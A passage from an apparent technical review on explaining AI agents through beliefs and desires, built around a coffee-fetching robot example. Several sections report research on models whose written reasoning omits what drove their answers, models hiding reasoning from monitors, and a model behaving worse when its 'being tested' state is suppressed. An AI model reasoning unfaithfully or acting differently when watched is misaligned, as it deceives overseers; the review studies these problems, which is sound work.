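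The model already uses phrases such as "staff card" and "Ann is out", so we no longer need to build a vocabulary for it, and we can ask it why it went to the shop. But the state s in π(a | s) now includes the *prompt*, the text that contains the robot's instructions, and changing one sentence of it can change what the robot pursues. "Keep costs down" may send it to the kitchen, and "impress the visitor" may send it to the shop. A belief-desire model that fits the robot under one prompt can therefore be false under another, even though the weights are the same.

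### Reasons the model writes down

Many language models write out their reasoning, or *chain of thought*, before they answer. On one trip, the robot might write in its log: "Ann is out and the visitor likes good coffee, so I'll go to the shop." This has the form of a belief-desire explanation, but it is correct only if those considerations produced the choice.

Researchers test whether a model reports what influenced its answer by adding a source of bias to the prompt and checking whether the written reasoning mentions it. In one test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and produced arguments for it. Of the 426 explanations for biased answers that the researchers reviewed, only one mentioned the source of bias.

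Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested models trained to reason at length. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C. If a model switches to C when given the hint, the hint almost certainly contributed, so a complete account of the model's reasons should mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent. The researchers also trained models on tasks that rewarded following a planted hint to a wrong answer. The models learned to follow the hint on more than 99 per cent of questions, but in five of the six set-ups they mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time.

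Planted hints are artificial, and a test without them found much lower rates of unfaithful reasoning. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" Some models systematically answered yes to both, with a plausible argument each time. The rate was 13 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. However, this test only detects reasoning that leads to a contradiction, so it would miss a robot that always goes to the shop because the prompt mentions it first but always cites the quality of the coffee.

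Written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model needs it to do the task. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) found that on tasks too hard to do without written reasoning, models struggled to hide their reasoning from a monitor unless they had a lot of help. But Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. She adds that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor through its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol. Fetching coffee is easy enough that a current model could presumably choose a destination without writing anything.

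A model that omits a hint from its stated reasons isn't necessarily lying. The hint may have shifted the answer without entering the model's deliberation, which in Malle's terms makes it a cause of the answer and not a reason for it. An investigator can find such causes by deleting one item from the prompt and rerunning the model many times. If the robot goes to the shop just as often when the prompt doesn't mention a visitor, the visitor probably wasn't why it went, although the robot may have had two reasons that were each sufficient.

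### Desires from paired choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for desires in models' choices. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes by answering only "A" or "B". The outcomes came from a set of 500 short descriptions, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They repeated each question and swapped the order of the options to estimate, for each pair they asked about, the probability that a model would choose one outcome over the other.

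They then fitted a *utility* to each outcome, a number that represents how much the model values it. They assumed that the utility of an outcome varies from one question to the next, with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the mean for kitchen coffee is 1 point above the mean for shop coffee, and each has a variance of 0.5 (invented numbers), the model picks kitchen coffee with probability Φ(1) = 0.84.

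Such a fit can fail because choices need not follow a ranking. A model might choose x over y, y over z and z over x. Mazeika and colleagues found that the probability of such a cycle fell below 1 per cent in the largest models. Larger models also chose more decisively, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices better. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models and four subjects, including animals and government policy. The utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices not used in the fitting, and at least 88.9 per cent for every model and subject.

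Paired choices can also provide evidence about whether a model values something as a means or as an end, which behaviour in a single fixed environment can't show. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting points and two end points. In one about coffee, one starting point leads to good coffee 70 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. If good coffee is worth 10 and no coffee 0, a model that values the starting points only as means should value them at 7 and 2. Larger models' utilities fitted this pattern better. The fit was poor when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely. This suggests that the models' preferences for the means depended on realistic beliefs about their likely results.

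### How far a single ranking goes

Critics object that the results depend on how the researchers ask. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that the cultural preferences models express are highly unstable across presentation formats. Mazeika and colleagues had tested for this in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini by changing the language, wording, option labels and surrounding text, and by adding typos. The utilities from the different versions correlated strongly.

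These findings may be compatible. The 500 outcomes range from owning a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, so a high correlation mostly shows that the large differences are stable. It could stay high even if many closely ranked pairs swapped order. Kitchen coffee and shop coffee are a close pair, as are the options in most of the choices that people ask an agent to explain.

Swapping the order of the options also hides a model's bias towards one position. A model that always answers "A" will choose each outcome half the time, so the fitted utilities will show it as indifferent. Swapping may be a reasonable way to cancel out the bias, but "it had no preference" would be a poor explanation of any single answer.

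*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies a stricter test than looking for cycles. Suppose a model picks kitchen coffee over shop coffee 84 per cent of the time, and shop coffee over tea 59 per cent. If it has one ranking and the same amount of noise for every option, it should pick kitchen coffee over tea at least 84 per cent of the time. Every model in the study violated this condition significantly, even with the prompt and the order of the options fixed, so no single ranking with equal noise could account for their choices. This doesn't necessarily refute the formula in *Utility Engineering*, which lets the noise differ between options. If tea's mean is half a point below shop coffee's but its variance is 4, the formula can give 84, 59 and 76 per cent for the three comparisons, which violates the condition with only one ranking.

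Several rankings at once would matter a great deal to an explainer. Suppose, as an invented example, that the robot's model attends to a different consideration on each third of occasions:

| Consideration | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | shop | office | kitchen |
| Distance | office | kitchen | shop |
| Not disturbing anyone | kitchen | shop | office |

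The robot then picks the shop over the office two times in three, the office over the kitchen two times in three, and the kitchen over the shop two times in three. It has a definite reason for each choice, but fitted utilities would be equal for all three places, and an explainer would wrongly conclude that the robot doesn't care where the coffee comes from. A belief-desire model can represent these reasons if each valuing includes the consideration behind it.

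Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about 10 American lives for one Japanese life, although the model may deny this preference when asked directly. They fitted the utility of N lives in each country as U = a ln N + b. If a is the same for both countries, the exchange rate is e^(Δb/a), where Δb is the difference in b. A rate of 10 requires a difference of 2.3 when a = 1, but only 0.23 when a = 0.1. A high rate can therefore mean that the model strongly favours one country, or that it favours that country slightly and hardly responds to the number of lives.

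A desire should also influence what the agent does. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest utility a little over 60 per cent of the time. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* measures models' preferences, then tests whether those preferences motivate them, and reports a gap between utility and behaviour. For the coffee robot, fitting utilities to its actual trips would be safer than fitting them to its answers about hypothetical trips.

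The robot also needs beliefs about what other people want, and those may be incoherent too. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked language models how much a person would pay for various items. If a model answers 4 dollars for shop coffee and 3 dollars for kitchen coffee, it should also answer that the person would pay 1 dollar to swap the kitchen coffee for the shop coffee. The models' answers were so inconsistent in this way that no single utility function could summarise them. The explanation "It went to the shop because it believed Jo would pay for better coffee" may therefore be true for one phrasing of the question and false for another.

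### When an internal state counts as a belief

A probe can often predict from a language model's activations whether a sentence is true. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions that an internal state found this way should meet before anyone treats it as a belief. The examples here apply these conditions to the robot.

- *Accuracy*: the state usually matches the facts on matters where the model is well informed. It should usually register Ann as out when the text in front of the model makes clear that she is.
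- *Coherence*: if the model registers "Ann is out" as true, it registers "Ann is in" as false.
- *Uniformity*: the same kind of state marks truth across subjects, for Ann's whereabouts as well as for the price of coffee.
- *Use*: the model's output depends on the state.

The conditions can be met to different degrees. Levinstein and Herrmann's earlier paper, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, showed why accuracy is not enough. Probes that identified true statements well often failed on the same statements with "not" added, presumably because the probes had learned a pattern that accompanied truth in the training sentences.

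David Chalmers sets a more ambitious target in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), arguing that researchers should explain AI systems in terms of *propositional attitudes*. These are relations to propositions, such as believing that Ann is out, wanting her to be out, or thinking it 80 per cent likely that she is. He proposes the challenge of *thought logging*, which is to build a system that records all of an AI's relevant attitudes over time. For the coffee robot, this log would supply the entries that a BDI program keeps in its belief store.

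Many existing tools find concepts, which are only parts of propositions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents in its intermediate layers. For the robot, it might return "Ann" and "empty". An investigator would still have to find out whether the model believes Ann's office is empty, wants it to be, or is only considering the possibility.

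### Translating activations into text

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe activations in text that comes closer to whole propositions. They train two copies of a language model together. One turns an activation into a short text, and the other reconstructs the activation from that text alone. Training reduces the squared distance between the original and reconstructed activations, which favors text that preserves more information about the original. The trained pairs score 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale where 0 is equivalent to always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect reconstruction.

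This objective does not require the text to be true or even readable. The researchers keep it readable by first training both copies on summaries of ordinary text and by penalising large departures from the starting model. The translations still include false details. For a passage about a historical dynasty, a translation might name a king whom the passage never mentions. The theme is usually right, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the translations of several neighbouring words.

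Editing the translation provides a stronger check. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, the translation of its activations into text mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house" in the translation, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. At sufficient strength, the edit worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though some of the results were clumsy, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The model evidently had something like a plan for the rhyme.

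Another case can be explained by something like a false belief. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The translations suggested that the model had taken the user to be a native Russian speaker. One of the prompts mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced it with champagne. The translations eventually led them to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language. The supposed belief about the user helps explain a single answer, whose causal history includes the faulty data.

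The method can also reveal beliefs that a model doesn't express, such as the belief that someone is testing it. The newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June* reports that translations indicated this belief in more than 5 per cent of cases on 10 of 16 evaluations, and that on 7 of those the model never mentioned it. A result just over 5 per cent means little, because the rate was about 4 per cent on comparison cases from ordinary use. Dubach's *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports a rate of 26 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems.

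Nobody can directly check what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measurement changed as expected. It fell when they made the tests more realistic. An experiment on an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, shows that such a state can affect behaviour. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the model showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests, but that the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent when researchers subtracted the pattern of activations associated with being tested. This provides evidence for Herrmann and Levinstein's "use" condition that the translations alone can't provide.

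Lindsey judged in December 2026 that tools for monitoring a model's internal states are useful but not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. An explainer should probably use them with the same caution. A translation such as "the user expects the best coffee in town" is a good hypothesis about why the robot went to the shop, and the next step is to change the prompt or the activation and see whether the robot still goes.

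### Model, character or program

A language-model agent's beliefs and desires could belong to the model itself, the character it is prompted to play, or the whole program. One way to choose among these is to ask what would have to change for the belief or desire to disappear.

A state belongs to the model if it persists when the prompt changes. The model's information about how espresso machines work is stored in its weights, and it affects the output whether the prompt describes a coffee robot or a travel agent. Preferences may also belong to the model if they persist across many prompts. Researchers who fit utilities hope to find such preferences.

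The character is the better choice when the prompt supplies the belief or desire. If the prompt says "You are Bean, a thrifty assistant", then Bean wants to save money, and this desire disappears if the sentence is removed. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role Play with Large Language Models*, recommend understanding much of what these systems write as the words of a character. They give the example of a game of twenty questions in which the model says it has thought of an object. If the user asks for the answer and then has the model generate it again, the model may name a different object that fits the same clues. The character claims to have chosen an object, but no object need have been fixed in the model. An investigator can test a stated intention with the same method, by restarting the robot's model many times from the words "I have decided where to go" and counting the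 destinations.

Some beliefs belong only to the whole program. Suppose the program keeps a file of notes, and one says that Ann is on leave until Friday. The model has no access to the note between calls, but the robot avoids Ann's office all week because the program adds the note to the model's input for each call. If the note is wrong, the belief can be corrected by editing the file. Limits on action can also lie outside the model. If the program blocks the command to open Ann's door, "it didn't want to disturb Ann" is a false explanation of why the robot didn't open it, even if the model gives that explanation itself.

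The program's logs can help here if they record the right things. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* lists what logging tools may record, including the agent's changing state, each operation's inputs and results, the agent's permissions, and any reasoning the model writes out. Without a record of permissions, an investigator couldn't tell whether the robot was being considerate or the door was blocked. The survey warns that even detailed logs may not provide sufficient evidence.

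### Does explanation by purpose still work?

Montese doubts whether explanations in terms of purpose remain reliable once an agent contains a language model. She argues that language models learn to predict the next word rather than what language means, and that this weakens the causal links between input and output that such explanations rely on. She leaves open whether reliable explanations are always possible for artificial agents.

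We can't settle this from the training objective alone, since the CoinRun network learned to run right even though it was rewarded for collecting coins. The rhyme experiment is some evidence against the doubt, because a model trained largely to predict words had a plan for a later word, and changing the plan often changed what it wrote. But the hint experiments support Montese, since the models' stated purposes often left out something that had determined the answer.

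A direct test would compare two versions of the coffee robot in the same simulator, one with a language model and one with an ordinary learned policy. An investigator would build a policy graph for each from the same number of trips, ascribe intentions at the same threshold, and count how many the robot fulfils on new trips. Suppose the ordinary robot fulfils 90 per cent and the language-model robot 88 per cent (invented numbers). The ascribed intentions are then almost as reliable for the language-model robot. The investigator should next rephrase the instructions without changing their meaning. If the language-model robot's figure drops to 60 per cent, the graph has omitted something about the wording that affects the robot's behaviour, and Montese's doubt is justified for that robot.

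The graph also needs predicates for the instructions. Without them, it would average trips made under "keep costs down" with trips made under "impress the visitor", just as a graph with no predicate for a full cup averages the outward and return trips through the corridor. One predicate per instruction is enough if the office uses only a few. If people give the robot new instructions every day, the investigator needs predicates for the users' goals, such as "the user wants to save money", and has to check that the robot responds the same way to different wordings of the same request.

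## Keeping a symbolic model in step with the policy

A belief-desire model that once fit the coffee robot may become false when the robot's policy or surroundings change. The developer may retrain the network, the robot may keep learning after deployment, or someone may polish the kitchen floor. *Drift* is the growing mismatch between the model and the policy it describes.

Developers who are still training the robot can record what it learns to expect. They can also put the learned network inside a BDI program that makes the main decisions. If the policy must stay unchanged, the investigator can use a *parallel model*, a belief-desire model that runs beside the policy and explains it without controlling it.

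### Recording expectations during training

Many reinforcement learning systems choose actions by their Q-values, which are estimates of total future reward. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) argues that these values don't determine which future the agent expects. In the paper's example, an agent first moves left or right for no reward, then chooses between a reward of 2 and a reward of 1 on either side. Both first moves therefore have a Q-value of 2, which doesn't show whether the agent expects to finish on the left or on the right.

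The theorem seems too strong in ruling out any after-the-fact interpretation whenever several policies are equally good. Someone who has the complete table of Q-values and knows where each action leads can follow the highest values step by step, which in this example leaves only the tie at the start unresolved. But the table doesn't record how its values came about. A Q-value of 3 for the kitchen trip fits both the robot that doubts the machine and the one that dislikes the coffee.

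Yau and colleagues therefore train a second table, the *belief map* H, alongside the first. For each action in each state, it holds the number of times the agent can expect to reach every later combination of state and action, with later visits counting for less. The two tables have matching update rules:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α[1(s, a) + γH(s′, a′) − H(s, a)]

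Here r is the reward for the step, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action with the highest Q-value in s′, and α sets how far one experience moves the estimates. The map 1(s, a) is 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else.

Suppose the robot goes from the corridor to the kitchen, which earns nothing, and presses the button, which earns 10. With α = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and both tables starting at zero, the entries for "go to the kitchen" develop like this:

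| After trip | Expected visits to the corridor | Expected button presses | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.225 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.45 | 4.5 |
| Many | 1 | 0.9 | 9 |

In every row, the Q-value equals the expected button presses times 10. Yau and colleagues prove that multiplying each entry of the map by its reward and adding up the results always gives the Q-value. This equality holds at the start, when everything is zero, and each update preserves it because both tables move by the same fraction towards targets that also satisfy it. The proof requires that both tables start at zero and that the reward depends only on the state and the action.

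The map can also show why the coffee robot's kitchen trip scored 6 in training and its shop trip only 1. Suppose the map contains one cup and 40 seconds in the corridor for each trip, plus 30 seconds in the lift and 20 in the street for the shop. Subtracting the kitchen's entries from the shop's leaves only the time in the lift and the street. At a penalty of 0.1 points per second, the lift accounts for 3 points of the 5-point difference and the street for 2. The supplement to *What Did You Think Would Happen?* uses the same kind of subtraction, H(s, a) − H(s, b), to explain why an agent prefers one action to another.

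Each change to a Q-value in this design comes with a matching change to the map, so drift is hardly a problem unless the reward changes. If the developer raises the reward for coffee from 10 to 20, the map immediately implies a value of 18 for the trip, but the Q-value stays at 9 until the robot has made more trips.

Size is a more serious obstacle. Yau and colleagues tested the method on a taxi game with 500 states and 6 actions. Its Q-table has 3,000 entries, but a full belief map needs 3,000 numbers for each entry, or 9 million. They suggest recording human concepts instead of states. For the coffee robot, the map could count only full cups, seconds in the lift and a few other predicates. If neural networks replace the tables, the starting values are random and the guarantee no longer holds, so the map is only an approximation.

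In the taxi game, the agent must pick up a passenger and drive to a destination. At first the map showed several overlapping routes, which narrowed to the shortest one as the trip went on. In blackjack, the map for an agent with a total of 10 showed it drawing until it reached a high total, with a peak at 20 because so many cards count as ten. These maps are easy to read, but they mostly confirm what we would expect of a competent player.

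### Whether a simulation would do as well

In the paper's published reviews (NeurIPS, 2020), one reviewer asked what the maps add to the much easier method of simulating the policy from the current state and recording where it goes. Yau and colleagues responded by comparing two blackjack agents, one that had trained well and one that had learned from a small, fixed set of stored hands. The second agent's map contained too many busts after drawing a card, which explains why it stopped drawing too early. A simulation deals cards from the real game, so it shows what would happen to this agent, not what the agent had learned to expect.

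The reviewer accepted that such cases can be constructed but wanted evidence that they matter in realistic settings, and there is still little. For predicting where a robot will go, simulation is probably better, since it works on a finished policy and needs no changes to training. The map is more useful when the robot is wrong. Suppose the kitchen machine worked on only three in ten training trips and someone has since repaired it. A simulation with a working machine shows the robot going to the shop but not why, while the map shows that the robot expects only 0.3 cups from a kitchen trip.

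Another reviewer asked how anyone could show that a map was wrong, and suggested using it to change the agent's behaviour. Editing the map would not change the behaviour, because the agent chooses actions using only its Q-values. On the realist reading, the map is a record of the experience that shaped the policy rather than a belief that causes actions. A fairer test would be to add the missing hands to the training data of the agent that plays blackjack badly, and check that it stops sticking early as the busts disappear from its map.

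Simulation also needs a good model of the world. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) compared simulation with reading an agent's internal state in Sokoban. They counted a prediction as correct only if it got all of the next five moves right. For MuZero, which explicitly searches through possible futures before each move, accuracy rose from 40 to 87 per cent when the predictor could see the line of play that the search had visited most. For agents without an explicit planner, access to the hidden activations helped only moderately. When the researchers made the world model inaccurate, action predictions based on internal plans lost less accuracy than those based on simulation. The results were mixed for predicting events, such as whether the player would step on a certain square.

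A developer who forgot to record an agent's expectations may not have to train it again from scratch. In *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2024) changed the part of an agent that estimates future reward so that it predicts each of the next N rewards separately. They retrained already trained Atari-playing agents this way with little loss of performance. For the coffee robot, this method would show when it expects a reward and how large, but not where it expects to be at the time.

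### A learned part inside a BDI program

Designers can avoid much of the problem by letting a symbolic program make the decisions. *An ML-BDI Reasoner to Support Crime Investigation in Digital Forensics* (Deconto, Teixeira and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates how many people were in a room from a building's sensors. A random forest, a learned classifier made of many decision trees, produces an estimate and a confidence score. A BDI agent accepts the estimate if the confidence is high. Otherwise, the agent applies hand-written rules to the sensor readings or gives no answer.

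The researchers deleted part of the test data to simulate failing sensors. The agent intervened about 210 times per run, and was correct roughly 75 per cent of the time. For each decision, it records the plan it used, the time, the confidence score and the state of the sensors. An investigator can use this record to establish why the agent rejected an estimate, but not why the forest estimated two people instead of three.

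The coffee robot could work the same way. A network would output that Ann is out, with a confidence of 0.9, and a hand-written goal-plan tree would select the shop. Winikoff's algorithm could then explain the choice from the tree, without inferring what the robot wanted. But if Ann was behind her monitor, the explanation would include the robot's false belief that she was out, but not why the network made that mistake.

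Winikoff's *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems* proposes extending such explanations by giving each component its own recorder and explainer, with a single interface that passes questions to the right one. In his example, an investigator asks why a self-driving car didn't stop for a pedestrian. The system answers that a car was close behind and that it couldn't perform another manoeuvre. The investigator asks further about the other manoeuvre and eventually learns that the image-processing component had not recognised the pedestrian, who was carrying packages, as human.

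Winikoff lists the unsolved parts of this proposal. Explaining why the car did *not* change lanes requires an answer from whichever component might have chosen to, and a record of past actions doesn't identify that component. The explainer for a learned component also has to use the methods available for neural networks, so a separate explainer makes it easier to find the right component to examine, but not to understand it.

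Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, restrict learning to narrow functions such as vision and leave all executive decisions to a BDI agent. Their example is a rover that inspects drums of nuclear waste. If an inspector asked why the rover can't go to a location, the agent would try out the instruction internally and report that the location is too close to a drum. Engineers can also prove properties of the agent mathematically before the rover runs. Luckcuck and colleagues had not yet built the system.

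The design works best if no learned component takes part in the agent's decisions, but in practice one often does. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) surveys 98 works that combine learning with BDI or similar agents. In 62 of them, a learned component generates, selects or improves plans, so it determines part of what an explanation would have to cite. Some systems represent intentions only as numbers inside a network, which Agiollo and Omicini criticise because nobody can then validate those intentions.

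They also found that only 25 of the 98 works update the learned component while the agent is in use, while the other 73 train it once. Freezing the component keeps its behaviour fixed, but it may become less useful to the agent as the world changes. Updating it can change what the explanations mean. Suppose a new version of the robot's vision network outputs "Ann is in" whenever her coat is on the hook. The goal-plan tree hasn't changed, and the program still produces the same explanation for going to her office, but "Ann is in" now means only that her coat is there.

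### A model that runs beside the policy

When the symbolic model runs in parallel with the policy, the policy still makes every decision. The closest published design is the mirror agent, which Persiani and Hellström developed in *The Mirror Agent Model* to make robots easier to understand. The robot has a probabilistic model of how it chooses its actions and a second model, with the same structure, of what a human observer expects it to do. A measure of divergence between the two models is low when the observer would attribute the right intention to the robot and high when they wouldn't.

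Persiani and Hellström use this measure to choose what the robot says and does. In one study, participants worked out a robot's goal much sooner when it announced its most informative actions first than when it listed its plan in order. In another, an agent had to pass through tunnels with coloured regions and earned a bonus for actions that revealed which colour it was seeking. With the largest bonus, its score for revealing the colour clearly rose from 0.30 to 0.51, but the share of tunnels it completed without hitting an obstacle fell from 99 to 87 per cent.

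The tunnel experiment reduces the mismatch by changing the policy to suit the observer. To explain a policy as it is, one has to change the model instead. An investigator could put a belief-desire model in place of the imagined observer and treat a rising divergence as a sign of drift. Persiani and Hellström didn't test this use, but it suggests a procedure:

1. Give the model the same observations as the policy, translated into predicates.
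2. Before the robot acts, record the action or destination that the model predicts.
3. Compare the prediction with what the robot does.
4. Raise an alarm if they disagree much more often than usual.
5. Find out what changed, refit the model, and check it on decisions that played no part in the refitting.

The prediction has to come first because, as with action rules, someone could adjust the model afterwards to fit almost anything.

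### When to raise the alarm

Some disagreement is normal, since the policy is probabilistic and the model incomplete. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model usually gets the destination wrong on 5 per cent of decisions. In 200 decisions, one would expect 10 disagreements. If the decisions are independent, the standard deviation is

√(200 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 3.1

A week with 13 disagreements is therefore unremarkable, but a week with 24 is 4.5 standard deviations above the average. A count that high would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 weeks, so the investigator can be confident that something has changed.

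Real disagreements are often not independent. A trolley that blocks the corridor for a whole morning may cause eight in a row, which makes counts as high as 24 more common than the formula implies. It is safer to measure how much the count varied from week to week while the model was known to be good.

A normal disagreement rate of five per cent is also optimistic. *xSRL* (2024) summarises a policy as a graph and measures how often the graph predicts the agent's actions. At best, the graph predicted 63.4 per cent of actions, for an agent that nobody was interfering with. At a normal disagreement rate of 36.6 per cent, the investigator would expect 73 disagreements in 200 decisions, with a standard deviation of 6.8. The same 14 extra disagreements would then be only about two standard deviations above the average, and the investigator would need nearly 1,000 decisions to get as clear a signal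 as before. Destinations should be easier to predict than individual movements, so a monitor for the coffee robot should probably compare destinations.

A count of all disagreements can also miss the changes that matter most. Suppose the robot used to clear the corridor whenever the fire alarm rang, but after an update it always blocks the corridor instead. If 1 per cent of decisions occur during an alarm, a batch of 200 contains about two of them. The reversal then raises the expected number of disagreements from 10 to 12, which is too small a change to notice.

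Counting these situations separately helps. If the model is normally wrong 5 per cent of the time in them too, two disagreements out of two would occur by chance only once in 400 batches. But separate counts also produce more false alarms. With 50 such categories, each containing two decisions per batch, about one batch in eight would set off a false alarm. The investigator therefore has to choose a short list of important situations in advance, and disagreements in any situation left off the list stay hidden in the total.

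A developer who has both versions of the network can compare them without waiting for a real fire alarm, by running the old and new policies on the same stored situations, including many rare ones, and listing every situation in which they act differently. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) offers a more thorough check for environments with discrete states. For a given situation, its algorithm finds the connected set of similar situations in which the agent would act the same way, and the smallest changes that would make it act differently. Elashkin and Grumberg recomputed these results during training and could see the policy go from erratic to stable. Comparing the results before and after an update might show that the robot still clears the corridor when the alarm rings, but no longer does so if it is carrying a cup.

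### A changed policy or a changed world

An alarm doesn't show what has changed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot used to reach the coffee machine on 86 per cent of its visits to the corridor and now reaches it on 57 per cent. A policy graph narrows down the cause because it stores the probability of each action separately from the probability of its outcome.

| | Before | Policy changed | World changed |
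|---|---|---|---|
| Robot chooses "go to the machine" | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| It arrives after choosing this | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| It reaches the machine overall | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

In the middle case, the robot sets off less often, so the investigator should look for a new desire, belief or preference. In the last case, it tries as often as before but overshoots on the polished floor. Only the model's outcome probabilities need correcting, and the desires it attributes to the robot can stay the same. The investigator shouldn't correct the robot's beliefs about the floor as well, because a robot that still brakes as if on carpet is acting on an old expectation that the explanation has to include.

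The separation is less clean than in the table, because action probabilities depend on the vocabulary. If someone fits brighter lamps in the corridor, a network with unchanged weights may respond differently to the new camera images. If the vocabulary has no predicate for lighting, this looks exactly like a change of policy. To check, the developer can replay old camera recordings through the current network. If it chooses the same actions as before, the policy is the same and its input has changed.

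A change in one row can also cause a change in the other. A robot that is still learning may find that it slips on the new floor and gradually stop going to the kitchen. A late measurement would show changes in both rows, so their order matters. If the outcome probabilities changed first, the floor is a likely cause of the change in policy.

### Refitting the model

The best demonstration of refitting comes from the group that developed the query method for action rules. In *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents*, Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava (2022) start with a symbolic model that was correct before the agent changed. In their example, a rover that could once collect rock samples with its battery half charged now needs a full charge. Relearning every rule would be wasteful, so their program first looks for the rules that are likely to have changed.

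The program can easily detect a new ability when the rover does something that the old model rules out, and it marks the relevant details as unknown. Lost abilities are harder to detect because the rover never attempts what it can no longer do. Nayyar and colleagues therefore have the agent find the shortest possible plan for a task. If the old model allows a shorter plan, the agent must have lost some ability, and the program marks the first action at which the two plans diverge. It then queries the agent about the marked details only.

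They tested the program on six standard planning problems, with a single recording of ten actions as evidence of the change. When half the details had changed, it needed far fewer queries than learning the model from scratch to the same accuracy. In the largest problem, which had 402 details, it needed 61 instead of 316. However, it can miss changes for which the recording contains no evidence. With more than half the details changed, accuracy was at least 70 per cent in five of the six problems, whereas the full set of queries always produced a correct model. It would be sensible to refit after small changes and start again after large ones, but Nayyar and colleagues do not say how large a change should be before starting again.

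Their method models what an agent can do, assuming a fixed vocabulary, deterministic actions and full knowledge of the state. It doesn't model what the agent wants, and adding desires makes refitting much riskier.

Suppose the robot values Ann's coffee at 10 and the shop's at 4, and it visits Ann whenever she is in. An update then lowers the value of her coffee to 3, and the robot starts going to the shop on many mornings when she is in, though it still detects her presence. A refitting program that holds the robot's desires fixed can revise only its beliefs, so it will wrongly infer that on those mornings the robot puts the chance of finding Ann below 0.4, since 0.4 × 10 = 4.

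The refitted model predicts the shop trips, so disagreement falls back to 5 per cent and the alarm stops. The manager has the camera cleaned, which makes no difference. Because different combinations of beliefs and desires can produce the same behaviour, a better fit after the revision is no evidence that the program revised the right part. Revising the wrong part is worse than an ordinary mistake in the model because it stops the alarm that would have led someone to look for the error.

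To guard against this, the investigator should keep both revisions until a trial shows which is right. For example, Ann could stand in the corridor in full view of the robot as it decides where to go. If it had been overlooking her, it should now go to her office for coffee, but if it has come to prefer the shop, it will still go there. The investigator should also keep the old model and the dates on which it applied, because explaining a trip in March requires the beliefs and desires the robot had in March.

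Even work on simpler symbolic descriptions has not kept them in step with the policy. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) presents a method that extracts readable rules from a policy and can replace the policy with them if the loss of performance is tolerable. The paper leaves to future work whether the rules could keep learning once in use.

Nobody has yet run a belief-desire model beside a learned policy through several updates while detecting each change and correctly attributing it to a belief, a desire or a preference. CoinRun would be a good place to try this, because a few training levels with a randomly placed coin can change what the network pursues. An investigator could fit a model to the original network, continue training with such levels, refit the model, and see whether it contains a new desire for the coin or a new belief about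 where coins are.

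## Testing whether the model is true of the policy

A drift alarm compares a belief-desire model with its own past record, so it can't show that the model was right to begin with. An investigator can check this with four tests, which take increasing effort:

1. Ask whether a belief-desire model describes the robot better than a plainer description does.
2. Compare the predictions of the two descriptions in situations that neither was built on.
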